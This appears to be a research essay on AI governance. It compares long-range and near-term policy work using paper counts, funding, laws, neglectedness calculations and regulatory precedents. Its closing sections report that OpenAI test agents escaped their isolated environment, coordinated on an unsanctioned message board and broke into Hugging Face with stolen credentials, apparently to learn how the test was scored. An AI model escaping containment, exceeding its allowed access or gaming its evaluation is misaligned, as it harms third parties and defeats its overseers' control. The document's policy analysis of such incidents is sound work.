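| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 9.5% |

The conference count is not a good measure of policy research. The conferences are mostly about machine learning and language processing, so the count leaves out law reviews, economics journals and think tank reports, where much of the policy work appears. Within the count, the two areas would be almost exactly equal if safety meant long-range and ethics meant near-term.

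The keywords don't match the near-term and long-range categories either. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "job automation" on the ethics list. A paper about a treaty on superintelligence could therefore count as ethics, while a paper about making today's chatbots resist malicious prompts would count as safety.

Their data are more useful for showing who works with whom. About 83% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors, whatever they study.

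The distance between the camps is also modest. About 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15% of pairs within ethics were connected that closely. Among authors with at least two papers in the data, 51% had used keywords from both lists. Researchers do tend to collaborate within their own camp, but a large part of the field doesn't belong entirely to either.

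In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how much research covers AI after its release to the public. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched all the papers for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

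After dividing credit for papers among the authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues attributed only six papers on behavioural problems, such as flattery and persuasion, to the companies and 16 to the universities. None dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. Both are central allegations in the lawsuits against OpenAI, so in this case researchers are neglecting a near-term problem.

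The 4% figure is a share of all papers on generative AI, and only about 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers were about safety or reliability. Of those safety papers, roughly a sixth were on high-risk topics. The search terms were also narrow. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. And companies may study deployed products without publishing the results.

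### Money

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown even faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund, a platform that makes and hosts such grants, lists the main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. The table gives its estimates in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Work on catastrophic risks, including technical research and policy |
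| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Model safety, biological and cyber defences, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Projects it recommends to large donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly reducing extinction risk from AI |
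| Others | 32 | 138 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The totals are approximate because some funders give money to others on the list, so that money is counted twice. Some of the money also goes to other causes. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI. The 2026 column is a forecast, but it is plausible for the largest funder. Coefficient Giving's September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $352 million in August alone.

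Most of this money probably isn't for governance. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude a separate amount for policy. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. That grant is more than 13 times the $11.9 million GovAI spent in 2025.

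Governance grants are usually much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Some grants near the boundary are larger, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and its economic effects for anyone who wants the data, including governments.

GovAI's budget also gives a rough estimate of what the whole governance field costs. GovAI spent about $340,000 per staff member in 2025. At that rate, the roughly 385 non-technical people in the 2025 staff count who work outside governments and AI companies would cost about $130 million a year, less than a quarter of the $566 million. This estimate is probably too high, since GovAI's budget also covered its fellows and a new London office.

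A precise split may be impossible because many organisations do both kinds of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from an AI safety research organisation, describes funding to expand the organisation's technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30 and launch a governance division.

The comparison with near-term policy depends on whether one counts research or the policies themselves. NHTSA's consortium on tests for driverless cars gets $5 million over three years, less per year than the largest typical governance grant from Coefficient Giving. The guaranteed-income trial that OpenAI helped fund paid participants nearly $40 million, more than three times what GovAI spent in 2025. Actual programmes for workers are larger still. The proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance programme would start at $700 million a year, more than all the funders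 in the table gave in 2025. It would spend most of that on helping displaced workers and little on studying what helps them.

Charitable funding could soon grow much further. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, nearly $40 billion would go to all causes annually. Anthropic listed its shares in November, according to the Associated Press. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI governance. More money also can't immediately produce experienced staff. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep theirs.

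### Laws and hearings

Legislatures have paid far more attention to near-term problems than to long-range AGI governance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 150 AI-related laws that US states enacted in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. The G20 countries passed 11 national AI-related laws in 2025.

Stanford HAI doesn't divide these totals by subject, but the examples it describes mostly address near-term issues, such as Utah's rules for mental health chatbots and California's for AI companions. The two main state laws on frontier models from that year are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If both are counted, they make up just over 1% of the 150.

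The true near-term share may be even higher, because Stanford HAI included a state law only if its text contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". Detailed state rules for driverless taxis would not count if they referred only to "autonomous vehicles".

The number of laws is also a poor guide to their importance. SB 53 applies to companies whose models have hundreds of millions of users, while another law might only set up a committee to study AI in schools. Stanford HAI says of its own totals that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

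Congressional hearings offer a partial breakdown by subject. Across hearings on AI in the House of Representatives from 2017 to 2025, Stanford HAI counted these witnesses:

| Subject | Witnesses | Share of all 283 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | 21% |
| National security and defence | 49 | 17% |
| Education and workforce | 15 | 5% |
| Transport and autonomous systems | 6 | 2% |
| All other subjects | 153 | 54% |

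Driverless cars and jobs, the standard near-term examples, together account for only 7%. Most of the other subjects, such as finance, privacy and health, are also largely near-term, and "general AI governance" can include anything from chatbots for children to extinction. The small share for cars and jobs therefore doesn't mean that the House spent its time on AGI instead.

### How the denominator changes the answer

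Brundage's 10% could now be far too high or far too low, depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Long-range share |
|---|---|
| US state AI laws in 2025 | About 1%, if only the two main frontier laws count |
| Conference papers on AI safety or ethics | About 45%, if every safety-only paper counts |
| Charitable funding for AI safety | Most of it, because the category excludes most near-term work |
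| People working on AI policy | Unknown, because nobody has a good total for near-term work |

The number of people working in each area is the measure closest to what Brundage seems to have meant. If 500 people work on long-range governance today, they make up less than 10% of the total, as he estimated, as long as more than 4,500 others work on near-term policy. He defined AI policy to include putting decisions into practice, so those others include regulators, company lawyers and the compliance staff who check hiring software. A few thousand companies with one such employee each would be enough, so his estimate is very likely still true on this definition.

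The long-range share is less certain to be below 10% if we count only researchers. About 325 people work on the long-range side, so their share is below 10% only if more than 2,925 researchers study near-term AI policy. Labour economists, road safety engineers, lawyers and ethics researchers could plausibly reach that number together, but only if we include people who study AI for part of their time. If we count only people who study near-term AI policy full-time, the long-range share could easily be well above 10%.

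## Why long-range governance has drawn fewer researchers

Few researchers work on long-range governance, even though on some accounts it could determine whether humanity survives. Several obstacles plausibly explain this. There is good evidence that most of them existed, but little evidence of how many researchers they kept away, because nobody seems to have systematically asked policy researchers why they chose one subject over another.

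### How a policy problem gets its researchers

Suppose two students started doctorates in 2017, one to study how automation affects wages or whether driverless cars are safe, and the other to study how governments could control AGI.

A student of near-term policy could easily find an agency that needed answers. NHTSA has to decide whether a car without a driver needs a brake pedal, and a labour ministry has to decide whether to pay for retraining. In his careers guide, Brundage directed readers interested in drones to the Federal Aviation Administration. But he wrote that it wasn't clear where in government long-term work would fit best, and suggested military and intelligence research offices or the White House science office.

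Researchers studying near-term AI policy have had data to work with. Labour economists have decades of payroll and tax records, and carmakers and police forces record crashes. Researchers studying long-range governance have had no AGI to observe and have had to rely on theory, forecasts and comparisons with older technologies such as nuclear weapons.

Research based on data is easier to publish. A referee at a transport journal can check whether a study counted miles correctly, but there is no agreed way to check a claim about how superintelligence would change the balance of power. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and the full Windfall Clause report both came out as institute reports rather than journal articles. It is plausible, but not documented, that this put off academics who needed journal articles to get a permanent job.

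The difference in research jobs is better documented. For short-term research, Brundage listed Oxford's work on the future of employment, large think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, consulting firms such as McKinsey, trade associations and several technology companies. His list for long-term research was much shorter. A specialist in AGI treaties also had fewer alternatives than an economist, who could go back to studying other parts of the labour market after losing interest in AI.

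Finally, researchers who study near-term policy can find out whether they were right. If a study predicts that a training programme will raise earnings, they can check tax records within a few years. In long-range governance, by contrast, Dafoe predicted in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that any plan for international control of AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger early, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have predicted, including espionage, the politics of Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials.

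Dafoe still thought the research was worth doing. He estimated that perhaps 80% of its value lies outside the written results, in assets such as trained people, credibility and contacts that would be ready when someone had to make a real decision. He may well be right, but funders and hiring committees can't easily measure that kind of value. Brundage acknowledged that people who work on existing problems can be more confident than long-range researchers that the problem is real and that they are helping.

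### Victims, voters and elections

Governments tend to ask for research on problems that their voters complain about. Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan found this pattern in Africa in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on economic development as high in all 14 strategies, and the emphasis on safety as low in six. When governments discussed risks, they mostly discussed disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job loss, and said little about the concentration of power or the risks of much more capable AI.

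Iluobe and Selvan suggest that near-term risks get more attention because they have identifiable victims and can be addressed with the kinds of rules governments already know how to write. Some of the victims are politicians. Altered audio clips circulated during Kenya's 2022 election, and a minister targeted by a fake recording can see the problem without reading research about it.

Another explanation is that governments short of money for hospitals and electricity treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because disinformation and job loss are already happening and because large technology companies influence which issues governments take up. Poverty also can't explain why richer governments focus on near-term problems, as US states did in most of the AI laws they enacted in 2025.

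The African study is limited because it relied on its own team's ratings of the documents, left out some material because of language, and measured what governments say rather than what they do. A government's statements can also be inconsistent. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low. The study is good evidence of governments' stated priorities, but it doesn't show that those priorities determined what researchers studied.

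Short political terms probably make this worse. Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years, so a 15-year treaty negotiation would last more than seven terms. A politician who starts such work is unlikely to get credit for it.

Scope neglect, the tendency to respond weakly to differences in scale, may also play a part. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, the best-known study of it found that people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. People may also respond weakly to the difference between a bad accident and the end of humanity. But researchers are trained to notice a hundredfold difference, and nobody has shown that scope neglect affects which policy problems they choose.

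### Uncertain dates and a speculative reputation

In 2017, someone who took the surveys of AI researchers seriously could expect AGI to be more than 40 years away, which was a decent reason to leave the subject to the next generation. Brundage concluded instead that uncertainty was a reason to start early, but that position requires more confidence that early work will still be useful when AGI arrives.

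The subject also sounded like science fiction to many people. Alexander Berger, who now runs the field's largest funder, told Smith that when he joined more than a decade ago to work on global health, he was a bit sceptical of the funder's interest in AI risk. A young academic with sceptical colleagues had more to lose than he did by taking up the subject. It is easy to find evidence that people considered it speculative. This reputation plausibly kept many researchers out, but the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

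### Dependence on a few donors

AI safety funding comes largely from one grantmaker. In Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of AI safety grants in 2025 and a little over half of those expected in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Coefficient Giving had directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, overwhelmingly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

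An AGI governance researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has fewer other funders to try than a labour economist, who can apply to a government ministry, a national science agency or another foundation after a rejection. This makes a career in AGI governance riskier. But Coefficient Giving also paid for many of the jobs that exist in the field, and the shortage of researchers would probably have been worse without it.

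This dependence is starting to ease. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Much of the future funding, however, will come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. TNW points out that if those shares fall, so will the budget for scrutinising AI companies. This funding also creates a conflict of interest, because research that makes a good case for strict regulation could reduce its funders' wealth.

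### What limits growth in 2026

Several of these obstacles have weakened much. Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Governments employ people to work on frontier AI and have laws to enforce. Researchers also have some real cases to study. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a researcher from Redwood Research (which Coefficient Giving funds) and two from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. But feedback on the worst risks has hardly improved, because nobody can observe a catastrophe and then try again.

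Money is no longer the main constraint either. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (lukeprog, 2026) says most of the available capital is unspent for lack of people to find and check projects. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that if the post stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned, and it closed an open call for proposals partly because staff were too busy looking for people to start new organisations.

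Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. The funders that Manifund listed in the summer had about 110 staff working on AI safety, though some of them probably do other work. Dividing the roughly $1.8 billion expected in 2026 by these figures gives about $16 million to $60 million per person.

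Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and some readers weren't convinced. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want other funders, some could spend more only on weaker projects, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated there was already one grantmaker for every 28 people in AI safety, which seemed like plenty. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker responded that finding founders and helping new projects takes far more time than approving applications. It seems funders could spend more just by accepting less certainty about each grant.

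FAR.AI, which also makes grants, has a shortage similar to Coefficient Giving's. It says on its *Grantmaking* page that "limited evaluation capacity" means it can consider only researchers nominated by experts.

The underlying problem is a shortage of experienced people. Muehlhauser says many generalist grantmaking jobs suit recent graduates, but Coefficient Giving can hire only so many of them before it needs more managers. Research training has a similar problem. In 2025, GovAI took about 80 fellows for three months each, an average of 20 at a time, with a research team of 17. Outside researchers can supervise some fellows, but a team that size couldn't take ten times as many and still read their drafts. Many governance jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship or a security clearance.

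This explains how organizations in the field can turn away thousands of applicants while complaining that they can't find staff. Rejected applicants find this infuriating, and several said so in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. Senior people take a long time to train, so more money won't solve the problem quickly.

### Does neglect make a problem more worth working on?

Brundage didn't think of the shortage only as a problem. He also saw it as a reason to join, since one more person might achieve more in a field with few people. The argument has four premises:

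1. Advanced AI could do at least as much harm as the AI problems governments already face.
2. More work on governing it would reduce that harm.
3. The first people in a field take the best opportunities, so each additional person achieves less.
4. Few people work on long-range governance compared with near-term policy.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first, second and fourth of these factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. It scores each on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference means a factor of ten, and adds the scores.

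For the third premise, the usual assumption is that benefits grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this is often approximately right for problems of unknown difficulty, and considered how to extend it to whole research fields and to lobbying. If S is the scale of the problem, k is how easily it yields to more work and N is the number of people working on it, then:

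benefit = S × k × ln(N) + a constant

extra benefit from one more person ≈ S × k / N

Suppose there are 100 people in AI policy, of whom 10 work on long-range governance and 90 on near-term policy. If S and k are the same for both:

(S × k / 10) / (S × k / 90) = 90 / 10 = 9

One more long-range worker is therefore worth about nine more near-term workers. The exact figure for adding a whole person is 8.6, because the value of extra work already falls as the field grows from 10 to 11 people. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the advantage is about 1.9 points.

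#### Are the problems equally large?

The best recent evidence on the scale of AI risks comes from a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own area, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that the risk might cause over five years.

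Assuming governments and companies take pragmatic measures, the experts estimated, on average, an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, 9% from AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, and 12% from dangerous capabilities. At first sight, this supports the assumption of equal scale. Using 9% and 11% in the calculation instead of assuming equal scale reduces the ratio only from 9 to 7.4.

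But the survey defined catastrophe very broadly, as anything that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, yet it falls in the same category as human extinction. The survey therefore suggests that near-term and long-range risks are about equally likely to cross a fairly low threshold by 2030. It can't show which would do more harm beyond that threshold, which is the main disagreement between long-range researchers and their critics.

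The percentages may also be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than average, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.

Some philosophers doubt that the largest long-range risk is likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful, and so would seek it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but replies that money is useful too, and most people don't rob banks because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power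 so much, and care about people so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad also criticises mathematical versions of the argument. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows, roughly, that under most possible sets of goals, a system does better by keeping its options open than by being shut down. Thorstad imagines giving such a system a huge set of harmless options, such as different ways of counting sheep, that it can never leave once it enters. By the same reasoning, most systems should count sheep. If that prediction seems silly, counting possible goals doesn't reveal much about what a particular trained system will do.

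Thorstad is less convincing on language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. That is reassuring about what the model says in a short conversation, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also built on language models, which can usually explain why breaking into another company's computers is wrong. A break-in is still far less serious than taking over the world, so the gap Thorstad identifies in the argument remains. His criticism also doesn't apply to dictatorship or war, which require only that people misuse AI.

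#### Does more work help?

An earlier revision of the 80,000 Hours framework, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, defined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. It suggested 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. Wage insurance has been tested, so a government can roughly predict what spending more on it would achieve, but any percentage for AGI governance is a guess.

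Experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with human goals from about 17% to 9%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, and they say the large reduction may simply reflect the higher starting risk.

The table shows how the ratio of 9 changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of one more long-range worker, in near-term workers |
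|---|---|
| Long-range work is 10% of the total, all else equal | 9 |
| Long-range work is 20% of the total, all else equal | 4 |
| 10%, but the expected long-range harm is a tenth as large | 0.9 |
| 10%, but doubling the work solves 1% of the long-range problem and 10% of the near-term one | 0.9 |
| 10%, but the expected long-range harm is 1,000 times as large | 9,000 |

Someone who agrees with Thorstad and someone who fears extinction could easily disagree about scale by a factor of 1,000 or more. That difference matters far more than whether the long-range share is 10% or 20%. We can use neglectedness to choose between two problems of similar size and difficulty, but not to settle this disagreement.

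#### Does each new person achieve less?

Taken literally, the logarithmic assumption also makes the first person in any field almost infinitely valuable, even if the field is empty for good reason. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the assumption fails when work does little good until every part is finished. A limit on training compute, for example, needs a way to verify compliance, inspectors, and the agreement of both the United States and China. It may achieve nothing if one of these is missing, so the tenth person to work on it could be more useful than the first.

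The essay also argues that a problem's neglectedness is weak evidence compared with even a brief look at the problem itself. This seems right, especially since the ratio depends on how one groups problems. Near-term policy as a whole has many researchers, but the 2025 count of papers from leading AI companies and universities found none on addiction to chatbots, so neglectedness alone would favor that subject over AGI governance.

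The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable, which they clearly aren't in 2026. An experienced manager who can supervise five researchers may add much more to long-range governance than the calculation suggests. A new graduate competing with thousands of others for the same 80 fellowships may add much less, because someone equally good would probably have taken the place otherwise.

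## How present-day AI policy shapes the governance of advanced AI

The choice between near-term and long-range work matters less if each helps the other. When governments make new rules, they usually borrow methods from older regulators, extend existing laws to new cases, consult people who have worked on similar problems, and respond to voters' concerns. Today's AI policy can affect the governance of advanced AI in all four ways.

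### From driving levels to "Levels of AGI"

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) modelled their scale of progress towards AGI on SAE's levels of driving automation. They thought the driving levels had made it easier to discuss policy and progress clearly, and they wanted something similar for AGI instead of a single endpoint.

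| Level | Performance | Narrow example | Risks expected from a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Misuse and mistakes |
| 2, Competent | At least equal to the median skilled adult | Siri | Misuse and mistakes |
| 3, Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | Economic disruption and job loss |
| 4, Exceptional | In the top 1% of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | Extreme risks, such as deceiving its operators |
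| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Extreme risks, and a military advantage for the first country to have it |

A general system reaches a level only if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. The same scale covers the risks of both job loss and human extinction, and Morris and colleagues hoped this would help policymakers give priority to nearer risks too.

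Unlike SAE levels, which show who is responsible for driving, AGI levels show only how well a system performs. Morris and colleagues therefore added a separate scale for autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and noted that a company could build AGI and choose not to let it act alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also adapted the driving levels to the autonomy of AI agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent, regardless of what the agent is capable of.

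Autonomy is probably the more useful idea for a regulator to borrow, because a company can document how much autonomy it permits and take responsibility for that decision. But limits on autonomy are of little use without controls to enforce them. OpenAI, for example, had intended the agents that broke into Hugging Face to stay inside an isolated test environment.

Performance levels also need tests that didn't exist in 2023. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and hesitated to say what share of tasks a system must pass. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original levels, wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there was still "no clear framework" for measuring progress. They proposed testing ten mental faculties and comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. This standard is easier to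 meet than a comparison with skilled adults, because software that writes legal briefs better than half the public could still be worse at it than almost every lawyer.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as evidence that such scales can anchor regulation. So far, the main frontier laws use training compute instead. A scale from biology has had more practical effect. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which specify how laboratories must contain different germs. Anthropic's levels are also linked to precautions, so a new rating changes what the company has to do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

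### Safety cases

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). With a safety case, the regulator assumes the system is unsafe until the company convinces it otherwise. In industries such as energy and transport, safety had traditionally meant following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't make companies think hard enough about what could go wrong.

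Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, proposed doing the same for frontier models. They sketched a case for a model that anyone with a free account could use:

- Objective: the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year.
- Argument: the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
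- Evidence: capability tests, reports from outside testers, and forecasts of how much better tools could make the model.
- Scope: the case allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and the company must write a new one if the model improves by more than that.

They offered this only as an illustration. Its main argument also no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause a disaster. The company then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to show this reliably.

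Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has made them a research priority. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In aviation, a safety case begins during design and continues until the system is retired. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of many earlier engineering decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Safety cases for frontier AI are mostly used to justify releasing a model that already exists.

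This is a fair criticism, but AI developers can't simply copy aviation. Engineers know fairly well how a stronger fan blade changes an engine, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

Safety cases have a long history and most practitioners believe they work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do. Safety engineers call the usual failure "paper safety", in which a company writes a reassuring document that nobody uses to make a decision.

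### Incident reports and near misses

Aviation distinguishes accidents from incidents. If the crew quickly puts out a small cockpit fire, that is an incident, but if the fire burns someone, it is an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes a public database of AI failures based partly on this system. The main difficulty was that aircraft accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything.

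The AI database has also had no equivalent of aviation's crash investigators, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out. Its entries include a patrol robot that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that told people with eating disorders to diet. Without investigators, readers often can't learn why these incidents happened.

Researchers then adapted the idea to frontier developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) used aviation as a precedent and argued that outside scrutiny would push less cautious companies to invest in safety. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system in a report requested by California's governor. They noted that existing regulators could act on some reports without new power over AI. Three months later, California passed SB 53, which requires incident reports. In October 2026, the Trump administration's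 Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The state laws mostly require actual harm before an event counts, so they leave out most near misses, which are an important part of the aviation model. This would matter less for cars, which crash often enough for regulators to learn from the crashes alone. For an AI catastrophe, near misses may be the only evidence available in time to prevent it.

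### How a product safety bill came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations:

1. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned about extreme risks, urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing talks among the member governments, proposed an article on the subject, but it mostly exempted such systems.
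2. In December 2022 the governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to come later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.
3. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.
4. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead.
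5. In December 2023 negotiators compromised on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk.

Having a bill already under way saved a lot of time. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 52 months after the original proposal. If the EU had started a separate bill when ChatGPT came out and moved at the same speed, its rules would have taken effect around April 2027.

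A weakness of product law is that it mainly applies once a company puts something on the market. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes can fall outside the rules. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap because it also covers how companies manage risks during development, but a company that never sells its most powerful model in Europe may have few duties regarding that model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which shows how much harm a model can do without being on sale.

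### The break-in and California's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July 2026. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

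State officials reacted within two weeks. On 3 August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, as the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes.

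California sued OpenAI on 16 November. As Boone describes the suit, the state claims that OpenAI deceived people about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. These kinds of claims are much older than AI. Governments have long used nuisance law against polluted water and blocked roads.

A nuisance claim helps here because the public doesn't have to be OpenAI's customer and a court can order the company to remove the danger, rather than only pay for past harm. This partly addresses the problem that damages are useless after a catastrophe. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

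The lawsuit builds on cases about ordinary chatbot harms. In June, Florida asked a court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The eight states that sued in October used a consumer protection approach from New Mexico's case against Meta, Hashim and Irwin reported. Lawyers took only a few months to extend arguments about social media and chatbots to autonomous agents, without waiting for new laws.

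In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026).

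OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. But pointing to the other labs could still help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than they were.

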